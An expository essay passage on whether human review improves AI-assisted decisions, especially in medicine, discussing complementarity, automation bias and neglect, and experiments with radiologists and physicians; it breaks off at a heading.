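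A test on existing records cannot show how much an unrecorded cue would have added. When the program is wrong about a baby, the cause may be a missing cue, or the case may have been unpredictable for anyone. Even if a cue was missing, a person would not necessarily have done better. Meehl's clinicians had information that the formulas lacked and were still usually less accurate.

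## The argument for a human in the loop, and whether the person adds information

A hospital that requires a doctor to approve a program's recommendations may have several reasons for it. Written out as premises, the usual argument is this:

1. The doctor has relevant information that the program lacks, or recognises patterns that it misses.
2. The doctor can tell when to overrule the program.
3. The doctor will keep this ability after years of working with the program.
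4. Someone must answer for the decision, and a program cannot.

The first three premises concern accuracy, and all three must hold for a doctor to improve the program's decisions. A doctor who knows something the program doesn't still makes its decisions worse by overruling it on the wrong occasions. The fourth premise concerns accountability. A family may want a person to answer for a death even if the program alone would have made fewer mistakes. This premise could therefore justify keeping a doctor in the loop even if the other three were false, though it would not make the doctor's review any more useful to the patient.

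An experiment can appear to support the first three premises without doing so. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) notes that many studies have found that people decide better with AI advice, mostly because the AI was more accurate than they were. The participants could have improved by accepting all of its advice, which raises the question of why they should be involved at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons. Accuracy justifies keeping a person in the loop only if the person and the AI together decide better than the AI alone. Researchers use the term complementarity when the two together decide better than either does alone.

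### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review found that formulas usually beat clinicians, also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. In it, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should bet against the prediction. Even a well-built formula can be wrong here, because broken legs are so rare that its data may not have included one.

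The example works because a broken leg is such strong evidence. Suppose the formula gives the man a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema, or odds of nine to one. A new fact should reverse the prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on evenings when he stays home as on evenings when he goes. A broken leg easily passes this test. But suppose the observer sees only that he looks tired, which is twice as common on evenings when he stays home. The odds of his staying home then rise from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18 per cent, so the observer should still predict that he will go.

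Many details about a patient, such as looking tired, can feel to a clinician like reasons to overrule a formula. In 1989 Paul Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reviewed the research on clinical and statistical judgment and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and make more predictions worse than they improve. The three researchers thought clinicians might gain an advantage by overruling formulas more sparingly, but said that nobody had studied this properly.

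### Petrov and the Vincennes

In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the air defence forces, had to decide whether the alarm was real and judged that it probably wasn't. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop*, one of his reasons was that the system had reported so few missiles. He was right. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

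Petrov's doubt was a little like knowing about the broken leg. The number of missiles came from the system, but he could ask whether a country would start a nuclear war with only five. He was probably not using the kind of expert recognition that fire commanders use. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition include practice with feedback, and no officer has had practice with real nuclear attacks. Petrov also did not want to be the person who completed the destruction of the planet. That is a good reason for not retaliating, but it would have applied equally if the missiles had been real.

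Five years later, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner climbing, as a civil flight would after take-off. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and thought a warplane might be attacking them.

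Petrov corrected a machine's error, whereas the Vincennes crew replaced correct information from Aegis with an error of their own. The comparison is inexact, because the Soviet system raised an alarm while Aegis supplied data for the crew to interpret. MIT Sloan Management Review warns against concluding much from Petrov's case alone, and adds that nobody knows how often warning systems correctly gave no alarm. The same caution applies to the Vincennes. Whether human review helps overall depends on how often people correct a machine's errors and how often they introduce their own.

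### When review helps

Suppose a program is right by itself in a share *a* of cases. A person reviews all its answers, corrects a share *w* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *r* of the right ones. Their joint accuracy is the right answers that survive the review plus the wrong answers that the person corrects:

joint accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

Review does better than the program alone if the person corrects more answers than he or she spoils, so that (1 − a)w is greater than ar. Rearranged, the condition is

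w/r > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the program is right. The cinema example follows the same rule, since a formula that is right 90 per cent of the time requires a ratio above 0.9/0.1 = 9.

The table shows the results when the same person reviews 1,000 answers from programs of different accuracy. In each case, the person corrects 40 per cent of the wrong answers and makes 5 per cent of the right ones wrong.

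| Program's accuracy | Ratio w/r needed | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 120 | 35 | 78.5% |
| 85% | 5.7 | 60 | 42.5 | 86.75% |
| 95% | 19 | 20 | 47.5 | 92.25% |
| 99% | 99 | 4 | 49.5 | 94.45% |

This person's ratio is 0.4/0.05 = 8, so their review improves any program that is right less than about 89 per cent of the time. With a program that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same quality of review does harm, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. To break even, the person would have to spoil only about 2 per cent of the right answers while still correcting 40 per cent of the errors.

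In practice, *w* and *r* may change with the program. The errors a very accurate program still makes may be on cases the doctor would also get wrong, which would lower *w*. A doctor who trusts the program more may override it less often, which would lower both rates. A hospital therefore can't measure the two rates with one program and assume they hold for its replacement.

The odds also differ between outputs of the same program. Nuclear attacks are so rare that almost any alarm is likely to be false, even if the warning system is good. For alarms, *a* is close to zero, so an officer with a fairly crude sense of what is plausible can improve on the system. When the system gives no alarm, it is almost certainly right, and an officer who launched missiles anyway would almost certainly be wrong. It therefore makes sense to let a person cancel an attack the system recommends but not start one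 without its recommendation.

So far, all errors have counted equally. If correcting an error prevents harm C on average, and spoiling a right answer causes harm D, review helps when

w/r > a/(1 − a) × D/C

Suppose the program that is right 95 per cent of the time decides which newborn babies get antibiotics. A doctor's review corrects 20 errors and spoils 47.5 right answers per 1,000 babies. If the 20 were infected babies whom the program had missed, and the 47.5 were healthy babies who now get antibiotics they don't need, the review is worthwhile as long as missing an infection is more than about 2.4 times as bad as treating a healthy baby. Most doctors would surely say it is. But if the 47.5 were infected babies whose antibiotics the doctor cancelled, the review would be disastrous. A hospital might therefore let a single doctor add a treatment but require two to cancel one. It would also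 have to count the time doctors spend reviewing 1,000 cases, which the formula leaves out.

### Similar accuracy and different errors

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses the term "opportunity" for the cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right. The size of the opportunity depends on how many errors the AI makes and how many of those the person also makes.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues worked out how much a person and a machine can gain from each other in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). They asked 145 people to sort pictures into 16 categories, such as bear and oven, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Each of the 1,200 pictures appeared at four levels of distortion. Five neural networks did the same task after different amounts of training on distorted pictures. A statistical model then combined the answers of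 two people, two networks, or one of each.

The model assumes that each judge receives a noisy signal about the right category. If the person's signal has strength h, the machine's has strength m, and their noise is equally large with a correlation of ρ, the best possible combination has strength

√[(h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)]

A stronger signal means higher accuracy. The researchers estimated correlations of roughly 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two networks. With these correlations and the person's signal strength set at 1, the formula gives the following results.

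| Machine's strength | Machine alone | Person and machine | Two machines | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.23 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.59 | 1.62 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.03 | 2.16 | 1.11 |

When the person and the machine are equally good, they make the best pair because their errors differ most. When the machine's signal is 1.5 times as strong as the person's, two different machines do better. Consistent with this, Steyvers and colleagues found that mixed pairs performed best only within a fairly narrow range where people and networks had similar accuracy. If the errors of people and networks were unrelated, that range would be wider, but by the formula two machines would still do better once their signals were about 2.4 times as strong as the person's.

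Their definition of complementarity is stricter than the usual one in one respect, because the mixed pair has to beat a pair of people and a pair of machines, as well as each judge alone. In the table, the person and machine together always do better than the machine alone, so a weaker judge can still help, although the gain almost disappears when the machine is twice as strong as the person. But a hospital that can afford a second opinion on every scan should ask whether it would gain more from a doctor or a second program of a different design.

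How the opinions are combined also affects accuracy. On the most distorted pictures, a person and a network together were right 64 per cent of the time when the researchers combined only their answers, and 75 per cent when they also used both judges' confidence and the kinds of mistake each tended to make. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* likewise gives two conditions for a successful team, that its members' confidence is well calibrated and that they err on different cases.

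In this study, a statistical model combined the doctors' opinions with the program's. A doctor who has the final say has to weigh the program's opinion against his or her own, and may do it badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of AI advice into the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge and the loss from using it wrongly. If the loss is larger, the person does worse with the advice than without it.

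One way to misuse advice is correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's opinion as independent when it rests on the same evidence. Suppose half the babies on a ward are infected. A nurse looks at a baby's temperature chart and puts the chance of infection at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. A program that uses only the same chart also gives 80 per cent. If the nurse treats this as independent confirmation, she will multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But the program has added no information, so the chance is still 80 per cent.

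By default, language models' errors do not seem to differ enough from people's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives strict conditions on how human and model errors must be related for the two to gain from working together, and finds that current models don't naturally meet them on several forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make the models err on different cases from people had only a limited effect.

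Seeing an AI's advice can also make a person less able to correct its errors, even if their overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases. Working alone, a doctor gets 70 of those 90 right, plus six of the ten that the AI gets wrong. After seeing the AI's advice, the doctor gets 74 of the 90 right but only two of the ten. The doctor's accuracy is 76 per cent both times, so a hospital that records only overall accuracy would miss the fall from six to two in the number of AI errors the doctor could correct. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* therefore recommends reporting a person's accuracy separately for cases that the AI gets right and wrong.

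### Testing what emergency doctors know

An expert can be less accurate than a program and still have information the program doesn't use. For example, a program might make perfect use of a baby's temperature. A nurse might notice only whether the temperature is high or low, but also see whether the baby is limp. The program may well be right more often, and comparing their accuracy would not show that the nurse has information to add.

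In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test of whether a doctor uses information that is not in the data. They find pairs of patients who look identical in the data and swap the doctor's decisions between them. If the doctor used only the data, plus some random variation, a swap is as likely to make the decisions better as worse. If swapping usually makes them worse, the doctor must have distinguished the patients by something else. The researchers repeat the random swaps many times and count how often the swapped decisions are at least as good as the doctor's own.

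The researchers tested this on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk from 0 to 23, uses nine facts about the patient, including blood pressure, pulse, two blood tests and whether the patient has fainted. The researchers treated admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42 per cent of patients met at least one of these criteria.

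| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Patients needing admission who got it | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors had poor overall accuracy because they admitted nearly everyone, to avoid sending home a patient in danger. The rule with the highest accuracy would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed admission, so accuracy is a bad guide here. But admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been almost as safe as the doctors' choices, with fewer unnecessary admissions.

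The swapping test nevertheless showed that the doctors knew something the score did not include. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made those decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in two. Chance would very rarely produce such a difference (p < 0.001). No program that uses only these nine facts, however sophisticated, could reproduce the doctors' decisions.

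The doctors' extra knowledge made little difference to the number of correct decisions. In the other 956 pairs, swapping the decisions did not change that number, because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. Swapping the decisions in a random half of the pairs would add about 40 errors among the 2,000 patients, so by this measure the extra knowledge raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

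Some of that apparent knowledge may be an effect of the admission decision itself. A patient in hospital is more likely to have an urgent procedure than one at home, so admitting a patient could help make the decision count as correct. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that affect outcomes. They think the problem is small here because a different specialist decided on procedures and the data showed which patients came back. These facts reduce the problem but do not remove it.

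Some of the information missing from the score could be added to it. The score does not include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. A doctor can ask, but a hospital could also add the question to the program's inputs. The test shows that doctors knew more than the nine facts, but not that they knew something no program could use. A language model that reads the full notes might have much of the same information, so the test would have to be repeated with everything the model is given.

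### Choosing which patients need a doctor

If doctors add something only for some patients, a hospital could ask for their judgment only for those patients. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for such patients in the same data. Few patients are exactly alike, so the researchers sorted them into seven groups. Within each group, no decision tree using up to three questions could usefully separate high-risk patients from the rest. Doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within these groups. But adding the decisions to the prediction for all 724 test patients reduced its average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a statistically significant difference.

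The researchers then considered every policy that, for each group of patients, admitted them all, sent them all home, or left the choice to the doctor. One policy automatically admitted the group at highest risk, 7.6 per cent of patients, and left the rest to doctors. Its results were the same as the doctors' because they had admitted everyone in that group. Another left only one group to doctors and automated 86 per cent of decisions. It admitted 97.4 per cent of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99.7 per cent for the doctors, and 54 per cent of those who did not, compared with 77 per cent for the doctors.

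Alur and colleagues warn that the second policy may be unsuitable for real use, since guidelines call for an automatic rule to catch at least 99 per cent of patients who need admission. Consulting doctors also adds little under this policy. Admitting everyone with a score above 2, without asking a doctor, catches 97 per cent and unnecessarily admits 57 per cent. The researchers also compared 2,187 policies on the same test patients, so the best results were probably due in part to luck.

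### Radiologists looking at the same image

Doctors in an emergency department can talk to the patient. A radiologist given only the same image as a program has no additional information, but might still recognise something in it that the program misses. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) tested this with 500 chest X-rays, eight leading programs from a public competition and three radiologists. One task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Overall, the radiologists and the programs did about equally well.

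On 148 of the X-rays, though, all eight programs marked the condition as present. The radiologists could partly tell which of these patients had it, and correctly cleared 43, 48 and 19 per cent of those who did not. So the radiologists recognised, from the image alone, a difference that the programs' answers did not reflect.

The finding depends on how the researchers established who had the condition, which was by the majority opinion of five other radiologists. If radiologists share a habit of reading certain shadows as harmless, the three would agree with the five even when that reading was wrong. A scan or a later diagnosis would be a better standard.

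Even if the majority opinion was always right, letting a radiologist overrule the programs would hardly have helped. The reported percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the programs were right about 106. The three radiologists also wrongly cleared some of these patients, and were right about 107, 97 and 107 patients in total. The second radiologist cleared the most healthy patients, 20 of 42, but missed 29 who had a collapsed lung. Letting that radiologist overrule the programs whenever they disagreed would have made the decisions worse, even though the radiologist had information to add.

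## Whether people can tell when the system is wrong

The argument for a human in the loop also assumes that a doctor can tell when to overrule the program. Researchers have tested this by comparing how well people, AI systems, and the two together do the same task.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

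To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large difference. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The margin of error for this loss is 0.07 to 0.39, so it is probably real but could be very small.

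The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study, which used the same design and participant pool for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
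| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so people had the same share of errors to find. On the bird task, they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors. On the review task, for every hundred answers, they changed four more from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human checking works best where doctors are already better than the program, which is where a hospital has the least reason to want it.

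Results vary a great deal between the experiments behind this average. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. The comparison also puts the combinations at a slight disadvantage, because both of the separate scores contain some luck and taking the higher one tends to pick the luckier.

Later work has mostly agreed with the original result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI, such as language models, and used almost entirely different studies from the original. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers,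 and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies. The meta-analysis found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together outperformed each alone less often than expected.

### Radiologists who undervalued a good program

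These averages show that people often fail to get the most out of an AI system, but not what they do wrong. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from past patients. Sometimes they also received the patient's clinical history, an AI system's estimate of the chance of each condition, or both. The researchers judged their answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

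The program was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their average performance, although seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did take the program into account, since the gap between their estimates and its own shrank by 18 per cent when they could see it. They did better when the program was confident that a condition was absent and worse when it was unsure, and these effects cancelled out.

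To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the program. The pattern that fitted best was roughly

final odds = (strength of the program's evidence)^0.26 × (radiologist's own odds)^0.88

The strength of the evidence is how far the program's estimate alone should change the odds for an average patient. The correct way to combine two independent pieces of evidence is to give both full weight, which means a power of 1 for each. The radiologists came close to this for their own reading but gave the program's estimate far too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect.

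If they had only underweighted the program's estimate, they would still have done better with the program than without it, because they would have moved in the right direction but not far enough. The harm came from correlation neglect, which means they treated the program's estimate as independent of their own, though both came largely from the same image.

Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40 per cent, and the program then estimates 30 per cent. For an average patient, going from 10 to 30 per cent multiplies the odds by about 3.9, so the program's estimate seems to support the diagnosis. By the formula above, the radiologist's estimate rises to 50 per cent. But the program has probably taken the same shadow into account and still estimates only 30 per cent, which may well be a reason for the radiologist to lower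 their estimate. Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of mistake in their data. When the program's estimate was between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists on average raised their own, while the researchers' model of correct reasoning would have lowered it.

The radiologists had seen 50 examples of the program's output and had to pass a comprehension test before they started, so they were not simply confused about what it did. Few thought the program was inaccurate. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people use AI recommendations, also found automation neglect.

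The standard of correctness was again expert opinion, but the results held under several other versions of that standard. Radiologists also varied, and 48 per cent did improve with the program. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the program alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the program's estimate.

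### Accepting wrong advice

Other experiments have found the opposite fault, automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the clearest example, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

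When the supposed AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Very experienced readers did best, but their share still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

People also miss a system's errors outside laboratories. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that a computer had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent this led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

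Radiologists gave a program too little weight in one study and too much in another. The studies used different images and presented the advice differently, which may explain part of the contrast. But the same habit can produce both faults, because someone who always moves partway towards the program's answer will move too little when it is right and too far when it is wrong. Telling such a person to trust the program more, or to trust it less, would reduce one fault and increase the other, since they still couldn't tell the program's good answers from its bad ones.

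Doctors can become more confident even when an AI's advice misleads them. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing advice from a fictitious AI. Correct advice raised the share of right diagnoses by 13 percentage points on one set of cases and by 17 on another. Wrong advice lowered it by 24 points, yet the doctors' confidence rose by nearly six points. If these effects held in practice, advice that was right more than about 60 to 65 per cent of the time would help doctors overall, even if they were poor at catching its errors.

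### Anchoring and reduced search

A wrong suggestion can mislead a careful doctor through anchoring, in which the first answer someone sees pulls their judgment towards it. An anchored radiologist may examine the whole image but still read an ambiguous shadow as the program suggested.

A suggestion can also lead a radiologist to search less for cues and never examine the part of the image that would have contradicted it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes a study of doctors who read mammograms with a program that marked suspicious areas. When an image was ambiguous, some doctors took the absence of a mark as reassurance that the patient needed no further examination. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* calls such mistakes errors of omission and distinguishes them from errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice. It adds that a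 high workload and time pressure make automation bias more likely.

People may look even less carefully when the program is better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which recruiters assessed job applications with AI of different quality. Those with the better AI read the applications less carefully and did worse than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Stopping early is often sensible, because checking a program that is nearly always right is mostly a waste of time. But doctors are asked to review the program's output because they can notice cues that weren't recorded, and they can't do that once they stop looking.

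Researchers often record only the final answer, which makes it hard to separate the two explanations. One way to test for both is to have people judge each case before they see the program's advice. The advice should then affect them less, because they have already examined the case and reached their own answer.

### A heart-sound program that stopped working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half listened and gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation, and could then change their answer.

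The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in testing. In fact, they had set the recommendations by hand, so that 90 per cent were right in the first block of ten recordings, then 60 per cent, then 50 per cent, and none in the last.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. They were less accurate than the AI in the block where it worked well and more accurate than it in the other three, so they did reject some of its bad advice. But in those three blocks they were less accurate than people working without the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

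In the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the others. With 24 people in each group, the samples are too small to conclude that judging first does harm, but there is no sign of the protection the researchers had expected.

The answers people gave before seeing the recommendation did not get significantly worse from block to block. They had already listened to the recording, so reduced search cannot easily explain why they then adopted wrong answers. Anchoring on the AI's answer does not explain it well either, because they had answered first. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system.

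When an AI disagrees with a physician about a single recording, she can reasonably doubt her own reading. Suppose she is right 75 per cent of the time, and believes that the AI is right 96 per cent of the time and that its errors are unrelated to hers. If they disagree, one of them must be wrong, and the odds that it is the physician are (0.96 × 0.25) to (0.04 × 0.75), or eight to one, so she should defer to the AI.

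The evidence against the AI only becomes clear over several recordings. If the AI really were 96 per cent accurate, this physician would disagree with it on about 27 per cent of recordings, or two or three in a block of ten. If it were always wrong, she would disagree on seven or eight. An accurate AI would produce seven or more disagreements in fewer than one block in a hundred. Counting that many would therefore give her strong grounds for suspicion, but she might defer to the AI every time if she judged each recording separately. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect a malfunction because they can monitor many cases at once.

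In the last block, the researchers also deliberately paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. They meant this as a further warning that something was wrong, but the wrong recommendations may therefore not be the only cause of the low accuracy there. The blocks also always came in the same order. A real program would seldom fall from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, though a smaller or slower decline might be even harder to notice.

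### When feedback hides the error

Participants in the heart-sound procedure got no feedback on which of their answers were right. Doctors might do better if they could see what happened to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

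The classification was useless because the drug had the same effect on both groups. The drug worked moderately well in the first experiment and had no effect in the second. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
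|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

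The physicians followed the labels and went on believing them. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked.

The physicians' own decisions helped hide the error. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would see about 19 recoveries among the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and about 14 among the other 30. The second group had fewer recoveries only because fewer of them got the drug, but the difference seemed to confirm the AI's labels. To detect the error, the physician had to compare recovery rates between the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients. In the second experiment, this was especially hard for the "highly sensitive" patients, because a typical physician left only six or seven of them untreated. The physician who spread typhoid on his rounds misread his record in much the same way, because he had also produced the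 results he was looking at.

The ratings may overstate how gullible the physicians were about the useless drug. The averages of 69.5 and 67.6 are close to the 70 per cent of treated patients who recovered, so some physicians may have reported that figure instead of what the drug added. But that would not explain why they rated the same drug about 20 points lower for patients with the other label.

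Vinas and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them that the AI might be experimental or unreliable. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, so deferring to the AI's classification may have been sensible. But the researchers argue that the recovery figures should at least have changed the physicians' ratings. Deference may therefore explain the physicians' decisions better than their beliefs after 60 patients.

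Feedback on a real ward is usually poorer than this. If a doctor accepts a program's advice to send a patient home, and the patient later goes to a different hospital, the doctor may never find out. Nobody is likely to investigate the mistakes that a doctor and a program make together. Kahneman and Klein's second condition for trustworthy intuition, practice with quick and clear feedback, applies to judging a program as much as to judging patients. A nurse may have had years of such practice with sick babies but none with the program's mistakes.

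### Advice from language models

Most of these studies used systems that gave a label or a probability. A language model can also generate an argument for its answer, and *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, confident prose will worsen automation bias. None of the studies the review identified had tested this directly.

Direct comparisons so far fit the older pattern. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, physicians scored an average of 29.0 for decision quality on five cases, and 33.6 when they worked with a language model. The model alone scored 33.8. Working with the model clearly helped the physicians, but there is no sign that their input improved on the model's own decisions. Five cases in one branch of medicine cannot settle the question, and the study could easily have missed a small contribution from the physicians.

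Language models already diagnose well by themselves. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of ways for clinicians and a language model to diagnose together, argues that flaws in how clinicians and AI work together may be a key obstacle to wider use. More accurate models would not remove that obstacle.

### Are the experiments fair to people?

Supporters of human review can reasonably object that these are unusual conditions for judging it. A physician who hears a recording through headphones cannot look at the patient, take a blood pressure or ask a colleague, and much of what doctors know that a program does not comes from those sources. Agarwal and colleagues found that the clinical history helped radiologists, which supports this point. Experimenters also often choose the program's errors, and may make them more frequent than a hospital would tolerate.

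*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, and most found benefits for people working with AI. But the studies measured success in different ways, and a benefit over doctors working alone does not show that the doctors improved on the AI.

A stronger objection is that participants rarely had a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the original meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers were correct. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.12, while without feedback they underperformed it by 0.17.

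The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations, the combination gained 0.30 when people got feedback and lost 0.31 when they didn't. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can check whether it leads to the right answer. Without feedback, people may find a bad explanation as persuasive as a good one.

Feedback is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. The margins of error for both gains include zero, and the 0.30 comes from only 24 results. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study got feedback after every patient but still did not learn that the labels were wrong. Berger and colleagues accept that feedback helps only if it is accurate and timely and the person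 can see the cues that matter. A warning is simpler and may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that a warning reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias, but the participants were 175 university students.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a program to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the embolisms the program flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12 per cent, though some radiologists still rejected half and others accepted nearly all. Patients' death rates did not change, although the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled.

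Rejections may have fallen because the radiologists had learned from experience that the program was usually right. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, as saying that radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence", and here the distrust, at least, had declined. But rejections would also fall if busy radiologists had stopped checking. To tell which happened, the hospitals would need to know how many rejected flags were real clots and how many accepted ones were not.

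## Whether expert recognition survives working with the system

The radiologists who rejected fewer of a program's embolism flags each year may have learned that the program was usually right. They may also have been getting less practice at finding clots themselves. If so, their ability to catch the program's errors could fade over the years, and accuracy would then no longer be a good reason to keep them in the loop.

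Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition include long practice with clear feedback, so expert recognition could fade if working with the system reduces either. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 scans a year and 100 of them show a clot. Working alone, she has 100 chances to find one. If a program marks 90 of them before she looks, she only has to confirm those, which is easier than finding them. The ten left for her to find are probably the least obvious. If she misses one too, she may never hear about it and so can't learn from it.

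### Bainbridge's irony

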